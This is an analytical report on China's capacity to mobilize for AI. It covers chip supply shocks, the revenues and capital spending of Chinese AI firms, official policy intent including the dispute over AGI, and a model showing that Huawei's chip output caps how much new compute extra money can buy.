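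### Exposure to a supply shock

A war or blockade around Taiwan would put more sudden pressure on China's chip supply than export controls do. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to shocks in semiconductor supply. It traced chips through input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, and modelled both a Taiwan shock and a wider break in trade. The estimate covers the whole economy, not only AI, because a missing cheap controller chip could also stop a Chinese factory from finishing a car or a washing machine.

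The crisis most likely to persuade Beijing to make an extreme mobilization effort could also create shortages throughout Chinese industry. Officials would then have to decide whether SMIC's wafers should go to AI processors or to the chips that ordinary factories need.

For AI chips alone, though, a Taiwan crisis might hurt the United States more than China. Nvidia depends on TSMC to make its processors, while Huawei has been moving its production to SMIC. If TSMC's factories stopped, the United States would keep its much larger stock of chips but lose most of its supply of new ones. China's small domestic output would then matter much more.

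## What Chinese AI companies earn and spend

China's six leading AI developers together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to Epoch AI's *How do Chinese AI companies make money?* (2026). Chinese companies spend far more on AI than these developers earn from it. In the third quarter of 2026, Tencent and Alibaba alone spent at a higher annualized rate than the state would under its reported 2 trillion yuan data-centre plan. Their accounts are the best evidence of whether weak revenue is limiting China's build-out, and therefore whether it would limit a mobilization.

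### How much the developers earn

Epoch AI compares annualized revenue, which projects a company's recent revenue over a full year. *Do China's “Six AI Dragons” Earn Only 10% of OpenAI Plus Anthropic?* by Zhang Yaqi gives the figures for September 2026.

| Company | Annualized AI revenue |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | $65 billion |
| OpenAI | $40 billion |
| ByteDance | $4 billion |
| Alibaba | $2.4 billion |
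| Zhipu (Z.AI) | $1.8 billion |
| Moonshot | $1 billion |
| DeepSeek | $1 billion |
| MiniMax | $0.8 billion |

The six Chinese totals add up to $11 billion, or about 74 billion yuan. Some are rough estimates. The research firm Rhodium Group puts DeepSeek's total at only $500 million, according to China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026).

The figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mostly cover sales of access to their models and leave out other AI business. Rao (2026) reports in *Cloud Profits Double as Alibaba Puts Ten Billion into Qwen* that Alibaba's AI-related products brought in 17.9 billion yuan in the third quarter. Over a year that would be $10.7 billion, almost as much as the total for all six developers. But some of it comes from renting chips to other AI developers, and the American figures leave out similar income at Microsoft, Amazon and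 Google. The ten-to-one ratio therefore fairly describes the developers, but not the two countries' whole AI industries.

### Five sources of income

Epoch AI divides the developers' income into five streams: consumer apps, access to models for other companies' software, projects for businesses and governments, licence fees, and indirect income from cloud computing and advertising.

Consumer apps have huge audiences but earn little. ByteDance's Doubao has about 380 million monthly users. MiniMax's apps averaged 27.6 million in the first nine months of 2025, and about 6% of those users paid. That is slightly more than the roughly 5% of ChatGPT users who paid in 2025, but Chinese subscriptions are cheaper. MiniMax's standard plan for making videos costs as little as 55 yuan (about $8), while ChatGPT Plus starts at $20. The gross margin on MiniMax's apps, the share of revenue left after direct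 costs such as running the models, was only 4.7%.

Zhipu's gross margin on selling access to its models was 24.6% in the first half of 2026, while Epoch AI estimates 70% to 80% for DeepSeek's V4 models. Zhipu earned a higher margin, about 49%, by installing models on the computers of state companies, banks and government bodies. This work provided 73.7% of its revenue in 2025 but 13.5% in the first half of 2026. The share fell because other revenue grew so fast and because Zhipu is moving away from installations. Each one requires separate setup and support.

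Licence fees so far are mostly income that Chinese AI companies hope to earn. Moonshot published its Kimi K3 model in July on terms that require large companies to negotiate a separate agreement if they sell access to it. Reuters reported that Moonshot wanted up to 30% of the revenue that Microsoft, Amazon and Google earned from K3. Moonshot could find the terms difficult to enforce, because American courts may decide that a model produced by automated training cannot be copyrighted.

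The largest companies can profit from AI without charging for it. ByteDance's video model has made short dramas so cheap to produce that studios released about 128,000 in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 33,000 in all of 2025. The studios buy advertising on ByteDance's Douyin app to find viewers. According to an industry insider cited by Epoch AI, this spending peaked at about 120 million yuan a day. Zhipu and MiniMax have no comparable business.

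### Why revenue is low

Even after a round of price rises, most leading Chinese models cost $0.04 to $0.50 for a standard task, compared with $2 to $4 for Anthropic's most powerful models, according to Huxiu's *Why Do Moonshot and Zhipu Sell for More Than OpenAI on Less Revenue?* (2026). A company charging a tenth of the price could earn a tenth of the revenue from the same amount of use, so the revenue gap exaggerates the gap in how much people rely on the models. The Daily Star's *China’s slim AI budgets are self-reinforcing* attributes the low prices to a price war that also includes cloud computing, where Alibaba faces a dozen or so rivals.

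Many Chinese models are also open-weight, meaning that the developer publishes the numbers a model learned in training and anyone with enough chips can run it. Competitors can then sell access to the same model, which can reduce the developer's revenue. Zhipu put GLM 5.3 Flash on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, at half price on 26 August and published its weights the same day. A day later, twelve competitors were selling access to it. By 15 September there were 26, and eight of them charged less than Zhipu. Total use of the model rose by 17%, but Zhipu's share of it fell from 88% to 22%.

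OpenRouter customers can switch supplier easily, so Zhipu probably keeps a larger share of the spending on its models elsewhere. But DeepSeek has a similar problem, and Epoch AI estimates that it receives only about 8% of what customers spend on its models. A developer gives up less revenue by giving its models away if it has too few chips to serve those customers itself. *Two Loops* (2026), published by the USCC, a US congressional commission, leaves open whether China prefers open models as a strategy or as an adaptation to such limits.

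Chinese businesses and consumers rarely pay for software, according to Goldman Sachs, and the leading chatbots are free. Low wages also give employers less reason to start paying. Average urban pay in China is at most about a quarter of the American level, so a tool that saves an hour of office work is worth perhaps a quarter as much to a Chinese employer as to an American one. But the chips that run it cost a Chinese supplier at least as much as they cost an American one.

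### Losses at Zhipu and MiniMax

Zhipu and MiniMax are both listed in Hong Kong, so they have to publish accounts. In the first half of 2026, MiniMax had about 18 yuan left from every 100 yuan of sales after direct costs (a gross margin of 17.9%) and spent 250 yuan on research and development, a loss of about 232 yuan before marketing and administration.

Zhipu's prospectus reported a net loss of 2.4 billion yuan for the first half of 2025, more than 12 times its revenue. That ratio is now out of date because Zhipu's annualized revenue rose from $74 million in January 2026 to $1.6 billion in August, according to Bianews's *Seven Chinese AI Firms' Annualized Revenue Reaches $10.7 Billion* (2026). Its gross margin was about 26% in the first half of 2026, so it still had little left to pay for research.

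Investors have covered the losses. Zhipu, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot raised 179 billion yuan in the first eight months of 2026, about 20 times what they raised in all of 2025. They are still small by American standards. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as Zhipu and MiniMax combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

### Growth in use

Tencent's WorkBuddy, an AI assistant for office work, earns little relative to how much it is used. It has more than 10 million daily users, who consume over 100 trillion tokens a day, according to Tencent's results announcement. All Chinese AI models together handled about 140 trillion a day in March. WorkBuddy's annualized revenue passed $500 million in mid-November, or roughly 1.4 US cents per million tokens. But its third-quarter revenue was more than five times its second-quarter revenue, so some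 Chinese customers now pay for software.

Alibaba earns much more by selling computing power. Revenue at its AI and cloud division reached 61.0 billion yuan in the third quarter, up 53% from a year earlier, and revenue from outside customers grew by 64%. The division made an adjusted operating profit of 8.8 billion yuan. Another division, which builds Alibaba's models and apps, lost 10.5 billion yuan on revenue of 4.4 billion. Together, the two divisions nearly broke even, although much of the cloud division's profit probably came from ordinary cloud services that have little to do with AI.

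Tencent's AI products are a heavier burden, reducing its adjusted operating profit by about 15 billion yuan in the third quarter. That profit fell by 6% to 68.1 billion yuan, but would have risen by 8% to 83.3 billion without those products.

### Capital expenditure

| Company | Capital expenditure, third quarter of 2026 | Change from a year earlier | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 81.4 billion yuan | +527% | 39% |
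| Alibaba | 50.5 billion yuan | +60% | 19% |
| Together | 131.9 billion yuan | | 28% |

*Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026) reports the spending figures, and dividing them by the companies' revenue gives the shares. As recently as late 2025, China's big cloud companies spent only about 10% of their revenue on capital expenditure, according to the bank UBS.

The two companies' annualized spending is 528 billion yuan, about a third more than the 400 billion a year in the state's draft plan. This estimate is based on one quarter, when Tencent's spending was unusually high. Tencent paid only 65.1 billion yuan in cash that quarter, as Zheng (2026) reports in *Tencent Says Capital Expenditure Will Still Be at Its Peak in 2027*. The annualized total is still 462 billion yuan using Tencent's cash figure, and 517 billion using both companies' spending over the last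 two quarters.

The comparison shows that private companies can move faster than the state's plan, but it is weaker evidence of how much compute they are getting. Their capital expenditure includes things other than AI, and some of it pays for data centres abroad. Alibaba also attributes part of its increase in spending to higher prices for chip components, which raise its costs without getting it more chips.

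ByteDance publishes no comparable accounts. It plans capital expenditure of up to $70 billion, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers*. That maximum, about 470 billion yuan, would by itself exceed the annual cost of the state's plan.

Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*, published in September, forecasts that Chinese companies, including the state telecoms carriers, will spend 932 billion yuan on AI infrastructure in 2026, twice as much as in 2025. The credit rating agency Moody's forecasts a similar amount, about $140 billion, for leading technology companies. Rhodium's figure is about 0.7% of China's GDP, the same share as the cautious sum of official announcements. Rhodium also forecast more than 1.2 trillion yuan for 2027, close to 1% of GDP, but that was before the November export rule.

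This spending has used up the free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu. Their combined free cash flow was 170 billion yuan in 2025 and minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026. Alibaba's was minus 34.5 billion in the third quarter. Alibaba held 474.5 billion yuan in cash and liquid investments at the end of June, according to its filing for that quarter, which would last more than three years at the third-quarter rate. It raised another HK$80 billion by selling shares in August.

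### Smaller plans for 2027

Chinese AI companies could shift a large part of their 2027 budgets toward Chinese chips after the November rule. Tencent had intended to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips and may move up to half of its budget for buying and renting Nvidia hardware to Chinese suppliers, according to unnamed sources in the Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Some of that money may go to Enflame, which Tencent backs. Alibaba plans to buy more from T-Head, and ByteDance plans to spend more on chips it designs itself.

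In-house chips give each company more control over its supply, but they don't necessarily increase China's total compute, because T-Head and ByteDance need the same scarce wafers and memory as Huawei. T-Head's next chip is due for commercial release in early 2027, and Alibaba expects its supply to grow through 2028.

Three of Reuters' unnamed sources expect total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow, and one expects Tencent's overall spending to fall. In November, however, Tencent's executives said that quarterly cash spending would stay near its peak through 2027 and then decline. An executive speaking to investors is usually a better source than an unnamed insider, but the Reuters report is two weeks newer, and the companies were still waiting to see how strictly Washington would enforce the rule.

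Alibaba has been more open about cutting back. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors that new rules on computing power could lead it to lower both its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity and its investment plan. All of China's computing drew an average of 22 gigawatts in 2025. At 2 kilowatts per chip, Alibaba would need 10 million Ascend chips to use 20 gigawatts, more than six years of Huawei's output at the 2026 rate. Wu also expects the rules and uncertain chip supplies to limit growth in cloud revenue to between 30% and 45% in 2027, before it recovers to 50% or more by 2028.

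### Whether weak revenue would stop a mobilization

A state can pay for computing that earns no revenue, as China paid for its atomic bomb. Beijing could replace all the AI revenue of the six developers for about 74 billion yuan a year, less than a fifth of the annual cost of its draft data-centre plan. It could also absorb the industry's current losses. Alibaba's models and apps and Tencent's AI products together cost the two companies about 100 billion yuan a year, or 0.07% of GDP.

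Replacing the other income that now pays for AI would be harder. Alibaba's shopping businesses made an adjusted operating profit of 38.9 billion yuan in the third quarter, but revenue from its main Chinese e-commerce business fell by 5%. Rhodium points out that such profits depend on household spending, which is already weak. If Beijing took money from households to pay for a mobilization, people would shop less and companies would advertise less, so Beijing would also have to replace the profits that Alibaba and Tencent lost.

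Rhodium argues that a lack of finance, as well as a shortage of chips, already limits Chinese AI investment. That is probably true of developers such as MiniMax, which would be in trouble if investors stopped buying their shares. The argument is less convincing for Alibaba, which still had ample cash when it warned of smaller plans in November. It reported faster third-quarter cloud growth the same day, and Wu blamed the smaller plans on rules and supply rather than a lack of customers.

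Revenue also shows where computing power is needed. Wu expects AI hardware to pay for itself within three years, and Alibaba says its chips are used far more heavily than those in the average AI centre. Alibaba has a reason to exaggerate, but a company that has to win paying customers is more likely to notice that a data centre is unwanted than an official who is judged on the number of racks.

ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* argues that government funding already has a disproportionate influence on what gets built. State investors supply about 25% of direct investment in Chinese AI and 47% in chips and servers. Banks, most of them state-owned, supply another 14% of the investment in chips and servers. Rhodium expects further state money to go mainly to chips rather than to model developers. That is sensible while chips are the main shortage, but it leaves developers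 dependent on customers and shareholders for money.

A developer's revenue would be a poor guide for Beijing in deciding which AI companies to fund. DeepSeek receives very little of the money customers spend on its models, so its revenue badly understates their value. Cloud revenue is a better guide because customers pay for computing power even when the model is free.

The companies' accounts therefore give little reason to think that weak revenue would stop a mobilization. There is more reason to think that a mobilization that ignored revenue would be wasteful, and the waste would matter most in chips. If state-directed centres kept their chips half as busy as Alibaba keeps its own, they would need twice as many to do the same work.

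## What China's leaders want from AI

On 7 December 2026 the Politburo, the two dozen or so officials at the top of the Communist Party, met to set economic priorities for 2027 and put domestic demand and employment first. Xinhua's *Xi chairs CPC leadership meeting on 2027 economic work, Party conduct* (2026) does not mention AI by name. The closest phrase is a pledge to "lead the new round of technological revolution". A government about to spend 5% of GDP on AI would probably have made a stronger statement about it.

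Official texts are imperfect evidence of intent, because Party drafters write them to instruct lower officials and to impress foreigners. The leadership could also be hiding a research project, as it did with the atomic bomb. But outsiders would notice an effort above 5% of GDP within months, because it would involve thousands of bank branches, building sites and local budgets. The best evidence comes from decisions that require China to give something up, since a government is unlikely to sacrifice computing power just to mislead people.

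### From the Politburo session to the five-year plan

In April 2025, three months after DeepSeek released its R1 model, Xi Jinping chaired the Politburo's first study session on AI since 2018. He said China had to "seize this critical moment and win superiority in the field of AI", according to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). He called for using the whole-nation system and concentrating work on advanced chips and basic software. But he also wanted AI development to be "strongly oriented toward applications", and he warned of unprecedented risks. DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI* points out that Xinhua's summary is the fullest public account of the session, so outsiders know only what the Party chose to release.

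The State Council (2025) issued its AI Plus guidelines in August 2025. They cover science, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and international cooperation. They set a target of 70% use of smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) by 2027, rising to 90% by 2030. The guidelines don't define how to measure use, so a province might report good progress just by counting new phones. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, a commentary for MERICS, Arcesati treats the numbers as signals rather than firm goals. The guidelines' passage on computing power has no numerical target.

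The 15th Five-Year Plan followed in March 2026 and runs to 2030. Martin Chorzempa, an economist who contributed to DigiChina's *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), counts nearly nine times as many mentions of AI in it as in the previous plan. The new plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to make China technologically self-reliant, according to Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*.

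Word counts are a better measure of attention than of spending. Ben Murphy, who translates Chinese policy documents at Georgetown University, notes that the plan gives leading companies more freedom on state-funded projects to choose their technical methods, partners and spending. In a mobilization of near-wartime intensity, the state would instead take many of those choices away.

Xi's longest public statement on AI since then was a July 2026 speech at a Shanghai conference, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026). He said AI must be "always under human control" and compared it to a fine horse that should gallop "with both speed and stability". He valued China's core AI industries at at least 1 trillion yuan and promised developing countries 5,000 places in training programmes. He was speaking to foreign guests and had reason to sound generous and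 cautious, so the speech is poor evidence of how he would act if he thought China was losing. It is more useful because it is consistent with the published version of what he told the Politburo in private fifteen months earlier, when he also combined fast adoption with control.

### The dispute over general AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people at nearly all mental work, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds them. Analysts disagree about whether China's leaders are trying to build either. The answer matters for mobilization because a government that expected the first country with AGI to gain a lasting advantage would have a reason to make enormous sacrifices.

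Arcesati emphasizes adoption, contrasting China's focus on using AI in particular industries with the billions American companies are spending in pursuit of superintelligence. The AI Plus guidelines support her view, since their stated purpose is to "promote the broad and deep integration of AI across all industries". Johanna Costigan, another DigiChina contributor, notes that the government's 2026 work report, which sets the tasks for a single year, didn't mention AGI. She thinks policymakers regard AGI as a long-term research goal.

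China's leaders can have very large ambitions for AI without planning around AGI. Arcesati describes an "all-in embrace" of AI by leaders who expect it to help with ageing, crime, weak consumption and climate change. An editor introducing Di's *China's AI Strategy* calls Xi's faith in AI "no less messianic" than the American belief in superintelligence.

The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, has published the fullest case that the Party is organizing for AGI. In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, Johnson (2025) argues that advanced research and widespread adoption are two parts of one strategy. Adoption brings growth and political support, while research could give China AGI under its own control.

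Johnson begins with the State Council's 2017 AI plan, which included research on "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory". In 2018 Xi urged scientists to "bravely venture into the uncharted zones of AI's frontiers". In 2020 the Beijing city government and the science ministry backed a new institute for general AI, led by Song-Chun Zhu, a computer vision expert who had returned from the University of California, Los Angeles. Beijing published measures to promote general AI in 2023, and Anhui province had a three-year plan for it. In April 2025 Shanghai called for projects in five branches of the field, including robots and brain-inspired systems.

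This is good evidence that Chinese governments pay for research on general AI, but weaker evidence for Johnson's main claim, that AGI is a top national priority. The local programmes he describes are small compared with the cost of data centres, and some were competitions for companies with AI products to sell. He also reads a lot into national documents. Because the AI Plus guidelines promote AI agents, he concludes that the State Council effectively made "applied AGI" a national benchmark. But an agent that books train tickets would count toward the same target, and the guidelines' sections on goals, models and computing power never mention general AI.

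Translation causes some of the disagreement. The Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean AGI, but it can also mean general-purpose AI, which is much less ambitious. The aisafetychina newsletter *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* warns that the term doesn't necessarily have the connotations of "AGI" in English. A Chinese official who uses it for a chatbot that can both write code and summarize a contract is describing something China already has.

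Five months after Johnson's article, the five-year plan did include the term, encouraging researchers to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Trivium China calls this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document, although the 2017 plan contained the same Chinese words in a longer phrase. Johnson was therefore right that the idea was moving up the official agenda. But *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complains that the reference takes up less than half a sentence of a 140-page document. Trivium China thinks the word "explore" may mean that Beijing doubts that ever larger models are the only route to AGI.

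Chinese AI companies are less hesitant. Johnson quotes Alibaba's Eddie Wu as calling AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training". These statements show what the companies want, and perhaps what they want investors to hear. Johnson also treats Wu's remark as a sign of the Party's view, which is a stretch because nobody has shown that Wu was speaking for anyone but Alibaba.

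The strongest recent evidence that people near the leadership take very advanced AI seriously is an article published on 16 November 2026 in the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*. It warned that AI might develop goals that differ from human expectations during an "intelligence explosion", and could even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, an American specialist on Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, jacquesthibs reports. The article appeared under what looks like a pen name, so it may not represent a decision by the leaders. It did not call for slower development, and in a follow-up on its website eleven days later, the journal asked governments to leave companies reasonable room to experiment.

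Both sides of the dispute accept that Beijing supports basic research and wants AI used everywhere, but they disagree about which would get scarce chips first. The policy documents can't settle that, partly because it makes sense for leaders with only a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's output to emphasize adoption, even if they badly want AGI. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China argues that the state can do little more to speed up chip research, so planners concentrate on getting more from the hardware they have.

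### Choices that slowed China down

Beijing's treatment of Nvidia is its most informative choice, because it reduced the supply of AI chips when Chinese developers were short of them. In July 2025, just after Washington agreed to let the H20 back into China, the Chinese internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in the chip. Officials then discouraged companies from buying it. In September, the regulator told large technology companies to stop ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip designed for China, the Financial Times reported.

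Chinese companies were buying H20s at a rate of about 163,000 H100 equivalents a year before Washington interrupted sales. If they would otherwise have kept buying at that rate, each year without the chip deprives them of compute equal to nearly a fifth of what Huawei will produce in 2026. If China's leaders had expected the AI race to end within two years, they would have bought every chip they could. They would also have had reason to stockpile chips, because Washington had already shown that it could stop sales without warning.

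Some of Beijing's motives for refusing Nvidia's H20 chips had little to do with how fast it wanted AI to develop. The H20 was slow for its price, officials may have feared hidden controls in the chips, and the refusal could have been a bargaining tactic with Washington. Protecting Huawei's sales might also give China more computing power in the long run. The refusal therefore suggests that Beijing was thinking more about the next decade than the next year or two, but it does not show that Beijing considered AI unimportant.

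The refusal of foreign chips was also not total. Arcesati describes a "mix-and-match strategy" in which companies use some foreign chips for their most advanced work while Huawei catches up. Chinese companies have also rented computing power abroad equivalent to about a million H100 chips, apparently without much objection from Beijing. A foreign chip in Malaysia doesn't replace a Huawei chip in a state-backed data centre in China, so tolerating it harms the domestic industry less.

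Domestic-content rules show how much the state will pay for self-reliance. Charles Sun of Yale, writing for DigiChina, reports that the finance ministry has proposed a 20% discount for domestic products when officials compare bids for government contracts. A Chinese supplier could then win with a price up to 25% higher than a foreign one. The state goes much further by requiring state-supported data centres to use only Chinese chips, since foreign suppliers cannot win that business at any price. Where builders had to remove foreign chips from unfinished projects, the state accepted extra expense and delay for the sake of self-reliance.

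Xi's warning to the provinces is harder to interpret. Trivium China (2025) had predicted after the April session that overexcited local officials would back local AI companies blindly. At a conference on cities in July 2025, Xi asked whether every province had to develop AI, computing power and electric cars. He also said that officials should answer for the debts they run up as well as for growth and big projects. He may have been putting sound finances ahead of speed, but he would also have reason to discourage local governments from building small data centres if he wanted a few enormous ones. The warning is good evidence that Xi dislikes duplication, but we can infer very little from it about how much AI he wants.

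The campaign against *neijuan*, or "involution", targets companies that cut prices until nobody makes money. In July 2025 a Party commission chaired by Xi called for curbs on disorderly price-cutting and the orderly closure of outdated factories. The main targets were industries such as solar panels and electric cars, where fierce competition had helped China lead the world. The government was therefore willing to give up some expansion for healthier profits and prices. This is less relevant to AI chips, which are scarce and getting more expensive, but similar rules could reduce the price war between companies selling AI models.

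In October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would restrict the deployment of certain models abroad but still let foreigners use them through websites and apps, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It exempts technology already published as open source. Chinese developers would lose some foreign business, but the controls would hardly slow research at home. The proposal suggests that officials now see AI as valuable enough to keep from rivals, which fits Johnson's argument better than most of the other choices do. The open-source exemption suggests that Beijing also wants foreigners to keep using Chinese models.

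Beijing has put self-reliance in chips above speed, even when this would clearly slow AI progress. It has also put financial and social stability above expansion in local construction and mature industries, though it is less clear that this has slowed AI. Beijing made these choices in peacetime. Mao's colleagues changed their minds about the Third Front within weeks when the Vietnam War escalated, and a similar shock could change Beijing's priorities again.

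### What else the leadership wants

Employment is the priority most likely to conflict with AI adoption. Nearly 19% of urban Chinese aged 16 to 24 who were not students were unemployed in August 2025. The State Council's AI Plus guidelines call for AI to help assess risks to employment and for innovation funding to favour areas that create many jobs. Officials can promote both AI and employment while AI mainly helps existing workers. If AI agents began to replace office staff in large numbers, the government, which has promised to put employment first, might slow adoption even if the technology worked well.

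The leadership also wants households to spend more and property prices to stabilize. The full Chinese readout of the December meeting calls for officials to deal with existing financial risks in an orderly way and prevent new ones, while macroeconomic policy stays "basically stable". This is compatible with the spending planned so far, but not with expanding credit fast enough to mobilize at near-wartime intensity. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *15th Five Year Plan (2026-2030) mentions artificial intelligence (AI)* reports that the plan has seven measures of public welfare, which include employment, healthcare and support for children and the elderly. These measures also give officials a reason to resist large transfers to AI.

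Warships and missiles compete with AI for money and engineers, but the armed forces also want AI. The five-year plan gives priority to "intelligentised" warfare, meaning greater use of AI, autonomous weapons and networked information, according to the defence publisher Janes. If the generals persuaded Xi that AI would decide a war over Taiwan, AI's share of resources would no longer depend on its commercial success. The plan does not disclose how much of the defence budget goes to AI, so Beijing's military intentions for AI are among the harder ones to judge from outside.

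The need to preserve Party control limits every other goal. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, argues that the AI race in China is inseparable from this need. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, similarly describes officials as focused on AI use that they can monitor and steer. The Party has accepted economic losses for the sake of control before. In November 2020 regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, an Alibaba affiliate, and over the next two years they cracked down on much of the internet industry, which scared off investment that AI developers could later have used.

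A crash programme would complicate Party control. Concentrating most of the country's chips at one company would make its managers extremely powerful, while putting the chips under a ministry might drive away the researchers who make the models good. Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). That belief makes rapid adoption acceptable to them, but the *Qiushi* article suggests the belief may not hold for systems that improve themselves.

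China's leaders also have a political reason to be cautious in 2027. The Party will hold its 21st National Congress that year, and the Politburo wants jobs, companies and markets to be stable before it. During 2026 the Party also ran a study campaign on what counts as a proper achievement for an official, and according to the December readout it will extend the campaign. If the campaign works, mayors will find it harder to win promotion by building data centres that sit empty, but they may also hesitate to build useful ones.

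### Signs of a change of intent

A real shift would show up in budgets and orders as well as speeches. The table lists the main signs and whether they had appeared by 7 December 2026.

| Possible sign | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| General AI becomes a national task with a deadline and a senior leader in charge | The five-year plan only encourages researchers to explore it |
| The central budget sets aside more than 1% of GDP a year for computing | No such budget; officials expect companies to provide most of the money |
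| Beijing encourages companies to buy and stockpile all the foreign chips they can get | Policy still favours Chinese chips |
| The state orders memory makers to switch from phones and computers to AI | No public order; HBM is still a small part of CXMT's output |
| The state pools chips owned by private companies | Alibaba and Tencent still set their own budgets |

The last three signs would be the most convincing because they would hurt companies that Beijing has protected. A deadline for general AI would be weaker evidence by itself, since ministries announce many deadlines. A large budget would be stronger evidence if the money was new and something else was cut to pay for it.

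American models advanced quickly in the autumn of 2026, but China's visible response has mostly concerned risk and diplomacy. On 20 November, the day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, President Trump said the two had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. China's account of the meeting is short and adds little detail, according to jacquesthibs. The *Qiushi* warning had appeared four days before Trump spoke. Leaders who believed in an intelligence explosion might race, try to negotiate limits, or do both. The public evidence so far fits negotiation slightly better.

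The Politburo's December readout did not mention AI, but this is limited evidence that AI has become a lower priority, because the readout is a short list of broad priorities. The Central Economic Work Conference, which usually meets within days of the Politburo, publishes a more detailed list. In December 2025 the conference called for an expansion of AI Plus. A similar line in 2026 would indicate continuity, while a passage that set out a sum of money for computing power would be a real change.

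The government's budget and work report in March 2027 will be a better test. Beijing can respond quickly when it wants to. Trivium China notes that AI agents became popular only a few months before the five-year plan appeared, and the drafters still included them. If the leadership has concluded since the autumn that AI deserves a much larger share of the economy, it will have had about four months to change the budget accordingly.

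## How much computing power a maximal effort could add

Suppose the March 2027 budget did give AI a much larger share of the economy. The money would buy compute only if somebody could make the chips and a power grid could run them. The compute that China can add in a year is therefore the smallest of three amounts:

**C = min(M ÷ c, P ÷ p, S)**

- **C** is the new compute, in H100e.
- **M** is the money spent in the year, and **c** is the full cost of one H100e, including its share of a building and a network.
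- **P** is the spare power, and **p** is the power that one H100e draws, including cooling.
- **S** is the supply of chips that China can make or obtain in the year, also in H100e.

Raising one of the larger amounts adds nothing to C until the smallest one rises too.

### What one H100-equivalent costs

Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for Huawei's Ascend 950DT, which has half the H100's rated speed. The chips for one H100e would therefore cost about $40,000.

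Each H100e at Horinger draws about 2.1 kilowatts. The property firm Cushman & Wakefield estimates that a mid-range data centre in mainland China costs $7.1 million per megawatt, according to TechNode Global. At that rate, the building costs about $15,000 per H100e. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* uses $6 million per megawatt. It also estimates that switches and cables add about 4% to the price of a large cluster of Nvidia servers. Huawei has to link more chips for the same performance, so a reasonable allowance for the network is three times that share, or $5,000 per H100e.

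The total is $60,000 per H100e, which could easily be wrong by a third in either direction. ChinaTalk's price of $8 million for a complete Huawei system of 384 chips implies only about $42,000 per H100e with the building included. Epoch AI's estimate of $6.4 billion for the Horinger campus implies $79,000. But that estimate equals $38 million per megawatt, the same rate that Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives for a typical American data centre full of Nvidia servers, so it may not reflect what Huawei paid.

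### Three levels of spending

The table uses a supply of 880,000 H100e, which is Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output in 2026. For available power it uses 160 GW, which is Goldman's forecast minus a safety reserve, and it allows 2.8 kilowatts per H100e.

| Spending | In dollars | What the money buys | What the power can run | Chips obtainable | New compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% of GDP | $59 billion | 0.98 million | 57 million | 0.88 million | 0.88 million |
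| 1% of GDP | $196 billion | 3.3 million | 57 million | 0.88 million | 0.88 million |
| 5% of GDP | $981 billion | 16.4 million | 57 million | 0.88 million | 0.88 million |

The result is the same in all three cases. Buying and housing all the AI chips Huawei makes would cost about $53 billion, or 0.27% of GDP, and spending more than that would add no compute. This limit falls to 0.19% of GDP with the lower cost per H100e and rises to 0.35% with the higher one. Including the other Chinese chip designers raises supply to about 1.1 million H100e and the central estimate of the limit to 0.34%.

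The NDRC's draft data-centre plan would cost about 0.3% of GDP a year, close to the limit of what Chinese chip production can absorb. James (2026) warned in June, in *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*, that the plan could run into that limit. Rhodium expects Chinese companies together to spend about 0.7% of GDP on AI infrastructure in 2026, well past the limit. Some of that money pays for foreign chips, data centres abroad, or buildings that will get their chips later, and some only raises prices. For example, if Huawei charged 50% more, the same 880,000 H100e would cost 0.36% of GDP.

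The power figure is generous because much of the surplus is in the wrong place and Goldman's forecast is for 2030. Even if data centres could use only a tenth of the surplus, they could run 5.7 million H100e, more than six times the supply of chips. In that case, power would limit the 5% case only if China could get several times as many chips as it can now.

### If memory doubles or foreign access closes

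Memory is the tightest limit on Huawei's output, so changes in memory supply affect the result most. The table applies the same $60,000 cost to Epoch AI's breakdown of Huawei's output by memory source.

| Supply of memory | Huawei's output in H100e | Share of GDP at which money stops helping |
|---|---|---|
| As estimated for 2026 | 880,000 | 0.27% |
| Chinese HBM doubles | 1.0 million | 0.31% |
| All HBM doubles, including foreign | 1.4 million | 0.42% |
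| No foreign HBM | 510,000 | 0.16% |
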